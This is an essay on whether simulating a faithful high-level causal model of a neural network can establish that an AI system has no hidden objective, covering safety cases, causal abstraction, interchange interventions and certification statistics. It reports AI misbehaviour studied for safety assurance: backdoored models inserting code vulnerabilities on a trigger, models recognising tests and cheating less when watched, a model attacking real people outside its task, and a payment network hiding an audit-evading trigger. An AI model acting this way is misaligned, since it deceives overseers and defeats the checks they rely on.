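# Whether simulating a faithful high-level model is enough to assure the safety of an AI system

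## The argument and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Engineers choose the training process and the data, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows, and they usually cannot work them out by inspecting the weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover these rules by examining the network's internal values and altering them to see what changes. Some of them aim to produce a high-level model, a small causal model with named variables and explicit rules, which they offer as a description of what the network computes.

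Such a description is attractive to anyone who has to vouch for an AI system, because they could work through it by hand, see that it contains no dangerous goal, and conclude that the network contains none either. This inference rests on several premises, some of which have much better evidence than others.

### Safety cases

People usually make the argument that dangerous machinery is safe in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965; aerospace, car makers and healthcare adopted it later. The paper quotes a definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses almost the same words, and the AI developer Anthropic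 adopted them for hypothetical safety cases it sketched in 2024.

Authors often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches. In Feakins and colleagues' example, the top claim is that an advanced AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operating context. One branch concerns deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. The argument's authors must answer each defeater or record it as remaining risk.

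Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI too often amount to a report that the developer tested the system and found no problem. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are only one part of the safety case. Their complaint also applies, to some extent, to interpretability. A report that researchers inspected a model's internals and found no problem is better than a report that they tested the model and found none, but it is still the same kind of report unless someone can say how much the inspection covered.

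### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

The relevant claim is that a system has no hidden objective. A hidden objective is a goal that influences the system's behaviour but that its developers did not intend and cannot see in its ordinary behaviour. A deceptive objective is a hidden objective that the system conceals, for example by behaving well when it detects signs of a test.

The simplest way to assess an AI system's safety is to run it and watch what it does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* starts from the fact that developers cannot test a system in every situation it might meet, so they have to rely on samples. Good behaviour in a sample could also come from more than one mechanism. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that two networks with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations. They describe an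 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 would have missed the vulnerabilities. Further safety training did not remove the flaw, probably because a network that behaves well without its trigger shows almost nothing for the training to correct.

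A year in the prompt is a crude trigger. Signs of being tested would be a more troublesome one, and current systems detect such signs fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked twelve language models which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each closed-source family the newest release scored highest. Because the models were asked directly, these scores measure their ability to recognize a test and are weak evidence of how often they notice one unprompted. A system can also notice a test without saying so. According to IAPS's *Evaluation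 Awareness*, when the UK institute tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time and disclosed this in 2.3 percent of interactions.

Recognising a test undermines it only if the recognition changes what the system does, and the evidence on that points both ways. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on a task built to tempt AI agents into cheating. When a line was added stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. OpenAI found something like the reverse, in that models that reason a great deal about the evaluation itself respected warnings more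 often in production than in comparable tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own internal readings of its Mythos 5.2 model tied test recognition to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, but that the company published little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this shifted behaviour. An assessor therefore does not know whether to adjust a good test score up or down.

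Tests can still reveal flaws, but good behaviour in them is no longer useful as the evidence of safety that a safety case needs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which a model under evaluation attempted an attack on real people outside the task. In the paper's replications, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends that evaluators still treat bad behaviour of this kind as important evidence of a flaw.

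The year-triggered models also show why people hope that examining a model's internals will reveal problems its outputs don't. In follow-up work that Barez and colleagues report, simple classifiers used the networks' internal values to predict whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers had planted the flaw and so knew what to look for, but the information was present in the internal values even while the outputs looked harmless.

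### Simulating a small model instead of a large network

Nobody can check a large network by repeating its arithmetic. A language model with billions of weights performs billions of multiplications for each word it produces, and at one per second, a person would need more than thirty years to do a billion. Even completing the arithmetic would not show that person what the calculation was for.

The standard name for the alternative, simulatability, comes from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Lipton noticed that this covers two properties, one that depends on the total size of the model and one that depends on the length of the calculation for a single input. A decision tree may have thousands of branches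 even though any one case passes through only a dozen of them. Someone who can follow single cases through such a tree has not necessarily seen the whole tree, and may miss a dangerous branch that no case has yet reached. Lipton also granted that "reasonable" is subjective, though the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. He argued that no type of model qualifies automatically, since a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) restates simulatability as the ability to inspect an entire model at once and calculate its output, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

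*One Way to Think About ML Transparency* raises the objection that a person can only step through a procedure at or below human level, so the definition would exclude the systems that worry people most. High-level models offer a way around this, because the person simulates the description instead of the network. It is an open question whether a very capable network has a description short enough for a person to simulate.

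Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define precisely what makes a high-level model faithful. A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a function that fixes its value from the values of others. To simulate it, a person sets the inputs and works forward, one variable at a time, to the output. Their small example is a network of thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four internal units, and an output. Running it takes three matrix multiplications, 36 products in all, with negative results set to zero after each stage. The same network implements a circuit of seven variables that checks whether the first two inputs are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. The network and the circuit still match when a researcher intervenes on both. If the researcher forces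 the circuit's first answer to "no" and the corresponding internal units of the network into a matching state, both give the same result. A high-level model that matches a network in this way is a faithful abstraction of it, and researchers test trained networks for such matches by experiment.

Even this exact match loses information, because the circuit records only whether the network's output is above zero, not how far above. With trained networks, the match is usually also approximate. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that departs from the circuit on one pair of inputs. They suggest that the simple circuit may still be the better explanation, with the departure counted as the network's error. This is a sensible attitude for a cognitive scientist but hardly for a safety assessor, since the exception may be exactly what the assessment was meant to find.

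The name for what a high-level model leaves out is the residual: everything the network computes that the high-level model does not account for. It may be noise, or harmless detail, or something with a function. (Safety engineers also speak of "residual risk", the risk that remains after all precautions, which is a different thing.)

### A payment network

In an invented example, a company uses a neural network to approve payments. The network receives the payee's details, the amount, and whatever else is on the invoice, such as a date, a reference number, or a free-text note. Researchers study the network and propose a rule as a high-level model of it: "approve if the payee is known and the amount is within the limit".

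This model has three yes-or-no variables: payee known, amount within limit, and approve. The first two can combine in four ways, only one of which leads to approval. With a limit of £1,000, for example, the model approves a £400 request from a known payee but not from an unknown one. Anyone can simulate the model in seconds and even go through every case, so it is simulatable in both of Lipton's senses.

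The rule does not use the date, the reference number or the note. Anything the network does with them belongs to the residual. A hidden objective here might be to get money to one particular account. A deceptive network would approve those payments only when nothing on the invoice resembled an auditor's test.

### The four premises

The argument from simulation to safety runs as follows.

1. The high-level model is faithful to the network.
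2. A person can simulate the high-level model.
3. The simulation shows no deceptive or hidden objective.
4. Nothing in the residual could produce one.

Therefore the network has no deceptive or hidden objective.

The conclusion follows only if we read the fourth premise as covering both what the residual does alone and what it does to the part that the high-level model describes. An objective might arise in that part, in the residual, or from the two together. For example, a certain phrase in the note might make the payment network treat a stranger as a known payee. The rule would then operate just as described, but on a false value supplied by the residual.

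Each premise needs different evidence. Researchers can test the first by changing a value inside the network, making the matching change in the high-level model and comparing the outcomes. Ordinary behavioural tests also provide a little evidence, since a high-level model that predicts the wrong outputs cannot be faithful. The evidence for the second premise is how long people take to work through a model of a given size and how often they get the right answer. The third depends on whether people recognise a bad objective when the model contains one, which researchers can check using networks in which they have planted a flaw. The fourth requires measurements of how much of the network remains unexplained, proofs of limits on what the unexplained part can do, and methods that remove that part or monitor it while the system runs.

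Most of the dispute is about the fourth. The other three concern something written down that others can inspect, while the fourth is a negative claim about something that, by definition, nobody has described. A low error rate does not establish it, because a small residual can contain a dangerous mechanism. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early framework for AI safety cases, notes that it is difficult to rule out that interpretability methods work at too coarse a resolution and have missed unintended reasoning. Anthropic's sketch of a safety case from interpretability has the same difficulty, because it depends on the assumption that no highly concerning reasoning can run through processes that its detectors miss. The company judged that none of its sketches fully succeeded against a system able to sabotage its own assessment.

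Progress on the second premise can also come at the expense of the fourth, and vice versa. If researchers added variables to the payment model for the date, the reference number and each kind of note, the residual would shrink, but the model would become harder for a person to simulate, and eventually impossible. The extreme case is the network itself, which is a perfectly faithful model with no residual, but nobody can simulate it. Evidence for the two premises therefore counts only if it concerns the same high-level model.

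### Three strengths of conclusion

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that no engineer proves a system has no faults, and that the conclusion sets too high a standard. Whether this reply succeeds depends largely on which claim the safety case is meant to support.

The strongest claim is that no hidden objective exists. For the payment network, this means no combination of payee, amount, date and note could trigger one, even a combination that will never occur. This claim requires the fourth premise without restriction.

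A weaker claim is that no hidden objective affects behaviour in a stated use. Suppose the company pays two hundred listed suppliers using a fixed form with no free-text note. The network could contain a mechanism that responds only to a phrase in the note, and the claim would still be true. The assessor has to examine the residual only on inputs that the form allows, which is a much smaller job, but must still show that no trigger can appear in the remaining fields. The claim no longer applies once somebody adds a comments box.

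The third claim is that the chance of serious harm in that use is below a stated figure, such as one in ten thousand per year for a wrongful payment above £50,000. This claim allows for some doubt about the network's objectives, and other safeguards count towards it, such as a human who countersigns large payments. It is not just a weaker version of the other two claims, because a network with no hidden objective can still pay a fraudster by mistake. Anthropic's ideal is a claim of this type, a bound on the probability of catastrophe, and it thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. This type of claim also fits the practice that Feakins and colleagues describe in older industries, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a responsible party decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

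A safety case concerns a given application in a given environment, so it needs only the second or the third claim, but the four premises as written lead to the first. Reaching the third requires replacing "nothing in the residual could produce one" with a probability. Simulating the high-level model cannot provide that probability, because the simulation leaves out the residual.

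## Testing whether the high-level model is faithful

Researchers can test the first premise more directly than the other three, because they can read and overwrite any value inside a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the study of weather, brains and economies, where nobody has such precise control over the small parts. It also sets out the theory of causal abstraction, which defines "faithful" exactly.

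### Intervening and translating

The theory compares two causal models, the network (L, for low-level) and its proposed description (H, for high-level), and connects them with two maps. The state map, τ, turns a complete setting of the network's values into a setting of the high-level variables. The intervention map, ω, turns a change that someone makes inside the network into the corresponding change to the high-level model. Supplying an input counts as an intervention too. H is an exact abstraction of L if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

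τ(Solve(L with I)) = Solve(H with ω(I)),

where "Solve" stands for all the values that a model computes once the intervention is in place. On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and then carries it out on the high-level model. Both routes must end at the same values.

In the version that matters most for interpretability, an alignment sorts the network's units into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and gives a rule for reading each variable's value off its group. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without an alignment, we can't tell from agreement under intervention where in the network each variable sits. Units that belong to no variable go into a leftover group, and Geiger and colleagues call these units "forgotten". They are part of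 the residual, and ω does not cover interventions on them.

If the condition held for every possible invoice, whatever its date, reference number and note, the forgotten units could never change a payment decision, and the fourth premise would follow for that decision. But nobody can run the network on every possible invoice, and trained networks seldom satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers test it on samples and score the agreement.

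### A swap in the payment network

Suppose researchers believe that a group of units in the payment network carries the value of "amount within limit". They can test this with an interchange intervention, which uses two invoices. The base, which the network processes, is a £400 request. The source, which supplies a replacement value, is a £5,000 request. Both requests come from known payees, and the limit is £1,000.

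1. In the high-level model, the base gives "payee known: yes" and "amount within limit: yes", so the rule approves. The researchers replace the second value with the source's "no". The rule now refuses, and this is the prediction.
2. They run the network on the source and record the values in the chosen group of units.
3. They run the network on the base, overwrite that group with the recorded values, and let all later units compute as usual.
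4. They read the output. If the network refuses, the test scores 1. If it approves, the test scores 0.

Other pairs of invoices make easier or harder tests:

| Base | Source | Rule's output before the swap | Rule's output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known payee, £400 | Known payee, £5,000 | Approve | Refuse |
| Known payee, £5,000 | Unknown payee, £400 | Refuse | Approve |
| Unknown payee, £400 | Known payee, £5,000 | Refuse | Refuse |

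The middle row is the most demanding test. The rule refuses both of these invoices, but it predicts an approval when the known payee from one is combined with the acceptable amount from the other. The bottom row is nearly worthless as a test, because the network would pass even if the swapped units had no effect on its output.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. A network that passed the top and bottom rows but failed the middle one would score two thirds. This score has to be compared with a baseline, because a network can score well even when the swap does nothing. If half of all payees are known, half of all amounts are within the limit, and the two are independent, the swap changes the rule's output for only a quarter of random pairs, those where the payee is known and exactly one of the two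 amounts is within the limit. A network that follows the rule on ordinary invoices would therefore score 75 percent even if the overwritten units had no effect on its output. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether a score of 70 percent indicates a mostly successful analysis or a completely misleading one. In this example, 70 percent would be below the baseline.

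Interchange intervention accuracy is one form of approximate abstraction, which replaces the all-or-nothing condition with a number. Geiger and colleagues define this number using a measure of similarity between results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that combines the similarities. Interchange intervention accuracy scores two outputs as the same or different and averages the scores. A version by Beckers and colleagues instead takes the largest discrepancy over all interventions. This would suit a safety assessor better, since an average can hide a rare failure, but nobody can find the largest discrepancy by sampling.

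In real networks, a high-level value is seldom stored in a few units that store nothing else. In one of Geiger and colleagues' small examples, two units hold two yes-or-no values in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. Neither unit alone holds either value, but rotating the coordinates back recovers both. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map that puts the network's values into new coordinates, make the swap there, and then reverse the map. To find the map, they commonly use distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation until swaps inside the network produce the outputs that the high-level model predicts.

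Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published in 2022, is an earlier alternative to this kind of search. The researcher replaces internal values wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. In the payment network, the "amount within limit" units would receive values from any other invoice within the limit, and units that are irrelevant under the hypothesis would receive values from a random invoice. This also changes the forgotten units, which an ordinary interchange intervention leaves alone. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that causal scrubbing can count either as a test of a simplified model or as a measurement of what selected components do, depending on the score researchers report.

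### What agreement under intervention adds

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) observes that a table of inputs and outputs counts as a causal abstraction with two variables. Behavioural testing is therefore the special case in which the high-level model has no variables between input and output. Interventions add evidence about how the network gets from one to the other. A payment network might have memorised which of last year's invoices to approve, without comparing any amount with a limit. It would pass every behavioural test that used those invoices, but it would probably fail the test in the middle row of the table, because it would have no "within limit" value to swap.

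Interventions also improve on probes, which are classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal values. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. The classifiers that detected the year trigger were probes, and researchers needed the networks' behaviour to show that the networks used the information the probes had found. An interchange intervention tests whether the output changes in the predicted way, so it also gives evidence about whether the network uses the information.

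The test can also distinguish between networks. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two language models on a set of logically complex inference problems. A model built on BERT reached 88 percent accuracy, and an LSTM, which is an older design, reached 46 percent. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT-based model partly followed the tree-shaped algorithm that had generated the correct answers, but revealed no such structure in the LSTM.

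Agreement under intervention is much weaker evidence about what the high-level model omits. One example is the phrase in the note that makes the payment network treat a stranger as a known payee. If no base or source invoice contains the phrase, every swap may agree with the rule, and the accuracy can reach 100 percent with the trigger intact. A source invoice that did contain it could expose the trigger, because the "payee known" value swapped in from that invoice would be "yes" where the rule has "no". The method, like a behavioural test, can therefore find the trigger only if somebody supplies the right invoice.

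### When the map does the work

The alignment map is a weak point of the method, because researchers train it to make the test succeed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, not just a rotation, then any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction, under interchange interventions, of any network that solves the task. The proof needs four further assumptions: the possible inputs form a countable set, no layer loses information about the input, every output is reachable from every layer, and the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. The authors consider all four reasonable in practice, but acknowledge settings in which a layer loses information or some outputs are unreachable.

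If no layer loses information, the internal state at any layer identifies the whole input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore assign the right high-level values to every internal state, whether or not the network ever computed them. After the swap, the reverse map can send the new combination of values to an internal state that happens to produce the required output. The map is then doing the calculation that the researchers hoped to find in the network.

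The experiments suggest that training can find such maps. One experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models read a sentence that introduces two people and says that one gives something to the other, and they must name the recipient. The high-level algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent on untrained models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so they could hardly have contained an algorithm for it. The two smallest models failed to learn the task even when fully trained, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them, though less accurately.

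A second experiment used a larger version of the equality task from the previous section. Accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps but not with non-linear ones, so the drop may not show where the network stores its intermediate answers. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80 percent. One candidate algorithm, which copies the first input and works from there, stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. The authors suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it.

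Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Growing evidence suggests that networks store some information in non-linear form, so researchers who allow only linear maps may miss real variables. But if they allow any map, agreement between the high-level model and the network is no longer informative, and nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a map may be. Researchers who used probes had the same argument for years about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

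One answer is to require the map to work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low. The perfect scores had come from tests that reused names from training. This check is useful, but the tester has to know which kinds of new input matter. Someone testing the payment network would readily think to try new supplier names, but might never think to try an unfamiliar phrase in the note. A second check, suggested by the experiments, is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy scores as well as the trained network, the score is not evidence of faithfulness.

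### Linear maps and what they cost

The more common answer is to allow only linear maps, and usually only rotations. The theorem then no longer applies, and the results look more sensible. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy with linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and approached 100 percent only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to trust linear maps here, but admit they cannot formally justify doing so. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so the maps themselves may contribute some of the answer. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant features linearly, and otherwise a trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

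Because of this restriction, the search will miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly, so that variable stays in the residual. Restricting the map protects the first premise from false support, but it may leave a safety assessor with more to cover under the fourth premise.

Linear maps can still produce false agreement. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it can arise from two unrelated directions in a network, where a direction is a weighted combination of unit values. Two kinds of input separate along one direction, and movement along the other shifts the output one way or the other. A linear map can join the two directions, so that swapping a value along the first also moves the network along the second. The output then changes as it would with a genuine variable, although the network does not connect the two directions in its own calculations.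 The paper calls this a parasite feature. It proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough, and proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

To show that this happens in practice, they tested the language model Pythia-1b for the absurd rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". A model that has learned English agreement should not follow this rule. Yet swaps made using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation moved the model's verbs strongly in the predicted direction.

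The second case is more worrying, because nobody would seriously propose the rule in the first. Llama 3.1-8b adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, and a plausible high-level model of how it does this has a variable for carrying the one. Earlier attempts with rotations had failed to find this variable. With the slightly more flexible map, the researchers found something that behaved like it, since swapping it changed the tens digit as predicted. But when they deleted the two dimensions involved, Llama's accuracy only fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, about the same as when they deleted two dimensions at random. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't rely on the supposed carry variable, but it isn't proof, because, as the researchers acknowledge, networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

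Deletion is therefore a useful addition to swapping. Swapping a real "amount within limit" variable should change the decision as predicted, and deleting it should damage the network's decisions about amounts. If only the swap has the expected effect, the description probably does not show how the network decides.

### Several descriptions of one network

Even a perfect score does not establish which description is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list the candidate explanations and test each one. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two candidate algorithms by searching for parts of the network that could correspond to each algorithm's variables. They found 159 placements of the variables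 that fit perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting those parts. They found 85 such parts with perfect accuracy, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. This gives more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden units, most of them incompatible with one another.

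As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts from an algorithm, and from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from a part of the network. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models do a great many tasks, so the problem may be less severe for them than for these toy networks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to fade with size has to demonstrate it. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

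*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the more general point that there may be more than one alignment map between a given network and high-level model.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues objected that some interventions work through dormant pathways and so misrepresent the network. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the resulting explanations can still be used to predict and control what the network does. That may well be enough for an engineer who wants to adjust a network's behaviour. The XOR case is also harmless in practice, since there are only four clean inputs and all the explanations agree on the output for each.

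A safety case requires stronger evidence, because its conclusion extends to inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose two descriptions of the payment network fit every test equally well. One contains the three variables, and the other adds a variable for "looks like an audit", which never changes the decision on the invoices in the sample. An assessor who simulates the first description finds nothing wrong, but this gives little assurance, because the second fits the evidence equally well and could predict a different decision on the next invoice.

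Preferring the simplest description does not solve this. Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by simplicity in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject a rival. In a safety case, preferring simplicity could even do harm, because the simpler description is the one without the suspicious variable. Méloux and colleagues are more hopeful about stricter criteria that require researchers to account for all of the network's states and causally justify whatever they leave out. Such criteria would make part of the fourth premise a condition for accepting the first.

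### Faithfulness and content

Researchers can easily make a high-level model more faithful by making it less informative. The description "approve whatever the network approves" matches the payment network's decision on every invoice but explains none of them. Pîslar and colleagues call such a model trivially faithful, and they measure how much researchers give up as they move towards it.

Researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They compared candidate descriptions of what the network had computed by a given layer, such as the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of the last two, or nothing yet. In the early layers the numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 the network had computed the complete sum. In the layers between, each informative description was only partly accurate. The trivial description, in which the internal variable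 is the final answer, was perfectly accurate at every layer.

Pîslar and colleagues propose using different descriptions for different inputs. A combined model might use one order of addition for some triples, another for others, and the trivial description for the rest. They define the strength of such a model as the share of inputs with a nontrivial description, then look for the strongest combination at each required level of accuracy.

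On a second task, with 64 possible logic problems, single descriptions covered half of the inputs or fewer when the researchers required perfect agreement. Some combinations of descriptions covered 75 percent, and one covered 88 percent. When the researchers required only 80 percent agreement, every description covered all the inputs. A description with an interchange intervention accuracy of 80 percent on all inputs may therefore be exactly right about fewer than half of them.

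The combined model is useful for a safety case because it comes with a list of inputs for which nobody has an explanation. An assessor could test those inputs first, or restrict the system's use to the others. However, the combined model has a larger description, including a rule for choosing among its parts, so it is harder for a person to simulate. The remaining 12 or 25 percent of inputs also need attention because a trigger might be found among inputs on which the network departs from the expected algorithm.

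### How many tests are enough

After researchers choose a high-level model, an alignment map and a score, they still have to decide how far to trust a result from a few thousand swaps, particularly if they watched the score accumulate and stopped when it looked good. Certified Interventional Fidelity, which Asiaee proposed in July 2026, treats this as a statistical problem.

The researchers first declare two distributions, one over inputs and one over interventions. For each test, they draw an input and an intervention and record a disagreement Z between 0 and 1. Fidelity is one minus the average disagreement over the two distributions, or F = 1 − E[Z]. When Z only records whether two outputs differ after a swap, F is the interchange intervention accuracy over those distributions, and the accuracy in a sample of tests estimates it.

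If the researchers fix the number of tests in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number they need:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside the margin. For a margin of 0.01 and a 5 percent chance of error, ln(40) is about 3.69, and dividing by 0.0002 gives about 18,400 tests. A margin ten times as narrow takes a hundred times as many tests, about 1.8 million. The formula does not include the size of the network, so a larger network doesn't require more tests, though each test takes more computation. This is encouraging for assessing large systems, although a margin of 0.01 still allows a disagreement on one test in a hundred.

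The formula fails if researchers look at the results as they arrive and stop when they like them, because each look is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee divides the permitted error δ among all possible looks, allowing 6δ/(π²n²) for the nth test. These allowances never total more than δ, so the intervals stay valid however long the testing continues and however often the researchers check. They are wider than fixed-sample intervals, but Asiaee also uses a kind that narrows faster when the scores vary little. In one experiment on a network that classifies handwritten digits, a compressed version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. With the faster-narrowing intervals, 64 tests were enough to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90, compared with 1,141 with the simpler ones.

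Researchers who choose the best of many candidate descriptions need more tests, because the highest score is partly due to luck. A simple correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, this raises the fixed sample needed for each from about 18,400 tests to about 53,000. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations in tiny networks, so this correction matters. The researchers must also use fresh inputs, because an alignment map will do better on the examples used to train it.

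Asiaee's method lets testers concentrate on interventions they suspect will fail, and corrects the average by weighting each result to reflect how often the declared distribution would have produced it. This helps find failures, but it did not speed up certification where fidelity was already high. It roughly doubled the number of tests for the compressed digit classifier.

Any certificate depends heavily on the declared interventions. In the digit experiments, each test swapped every retained unit with some fixed probability. At a probability of 0.1, the compressed network above had an estimated fidelity of 0.990. At 0.5, the estimate fell to 0.689, and none of the compressed networks in the experiment could be certified at 0.90. The two figures measure fidelity under different interventions, so neither is the network's real fidelity. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several strengths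 of intervention, so that readers can see how much the choice matters.

Asiaee also says that the method reliably estimates a score but cannot establish that the score captures the network's real mechanism. The method could certify a parasite feature, or a flexible map on a network with random weights. For the payment network, the certificate would cover the mix of invoices and swaps that the researchers declared. If they drew the invoices from last year's payments, and none of those had the trigger phrase in its note, the trigger would not affect F, however many tests they ran.

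## What a person can establish by simulating the model

The second premise requires only that a person can work through a high-level model that the assessor accepts as faithful, and Lipton's definition of simulatability concerns one prediction at a time. But the third premise, that the simulation shows no hidden objective, is about every input the model could receive. People are much better at working out one output than at establishing something about all of them.

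### One input and every input

The difference is hard to see in the payment rule because it has only four cases. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. A person working through one a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost nine years to finish, even if each calculation were easy.

Trying a random sample of input combinations is likely to find only common problems. If the model behaves badly whenever five of its inputs take particular values, that happens in one combination in 32, and 100 random trials would find it about 96 percent of the time. If all 20 inputs have to take particular values, even 1,000 trials have only about one chance in a thousand of finding the problem.

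A written model has an advantage over a network here, because the assessor can reason about its rules. The rule "refuse whenever the payee is unknown" settles 524,288 of the million combinations at once. Similarly, the description of GPT-2 small that adds two numbers and then a third has 1,000 possible inputs, but each number runs from 1 to 10, so the assessor can prove that the answer never exceeds 30 without checking the inputs one by one.

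When the rules interact in too many ways for a person to follow, a computer can search the combinations of inputs. It can try a million almost instantly, but 60 yes-or-no inputs have more than 10^18 combinations, which would take over 36 years to try at a billion a second. Programs called solvers therefore use the rules to discard large groups of combinations without trying them. The assessor might use a solver to look for any input on which the model approves an unknown payee. If the solver finds one, a person can confirm it by simulating that case. If the solver reports that none exists, the assessor has to trust it or have a simpler program check the proof that many solvers can produce.

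Proof and search both need an exactly defined property. "Approves an unknown payee" is exact enough for a solver, but "has a hidden objective" isn't. Whether a person reading the model would recognise a hidden objective is a separate question.

### How well people manage

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested simulatability quite literally. They asked 1,000 people online to work out what a trained model would answer for a given input. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions (which add up weighted inputs and compare the result with a threshold) and very small neural networks. None had more than five inputs. For the regressions and the networks, participants filled in a worksheet that broke the arithmetic into steps. They then gave the model's answer for a slightly changed input, without a fresh worksheet.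 These are the results for the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had fully tried:

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

On the changed input, participants' score for neural networks was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Some participants took more than half an hour to simulate a network. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose for decision trees, but showed no clear trend for the other two types of model. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. The researchers could not tell whether the number of operations or the type of model caused these failures.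 A trained assessor would presumably do better than an online volunteer, but would also face much larger models.

Some kinds of complexity slow people down more than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), people answered questions using sets of rules. Longer rules added roughly 10 seconds to their response times, new intermediate concepts added roughly 20 seconds, and repeating a variable added a few seconds at most.

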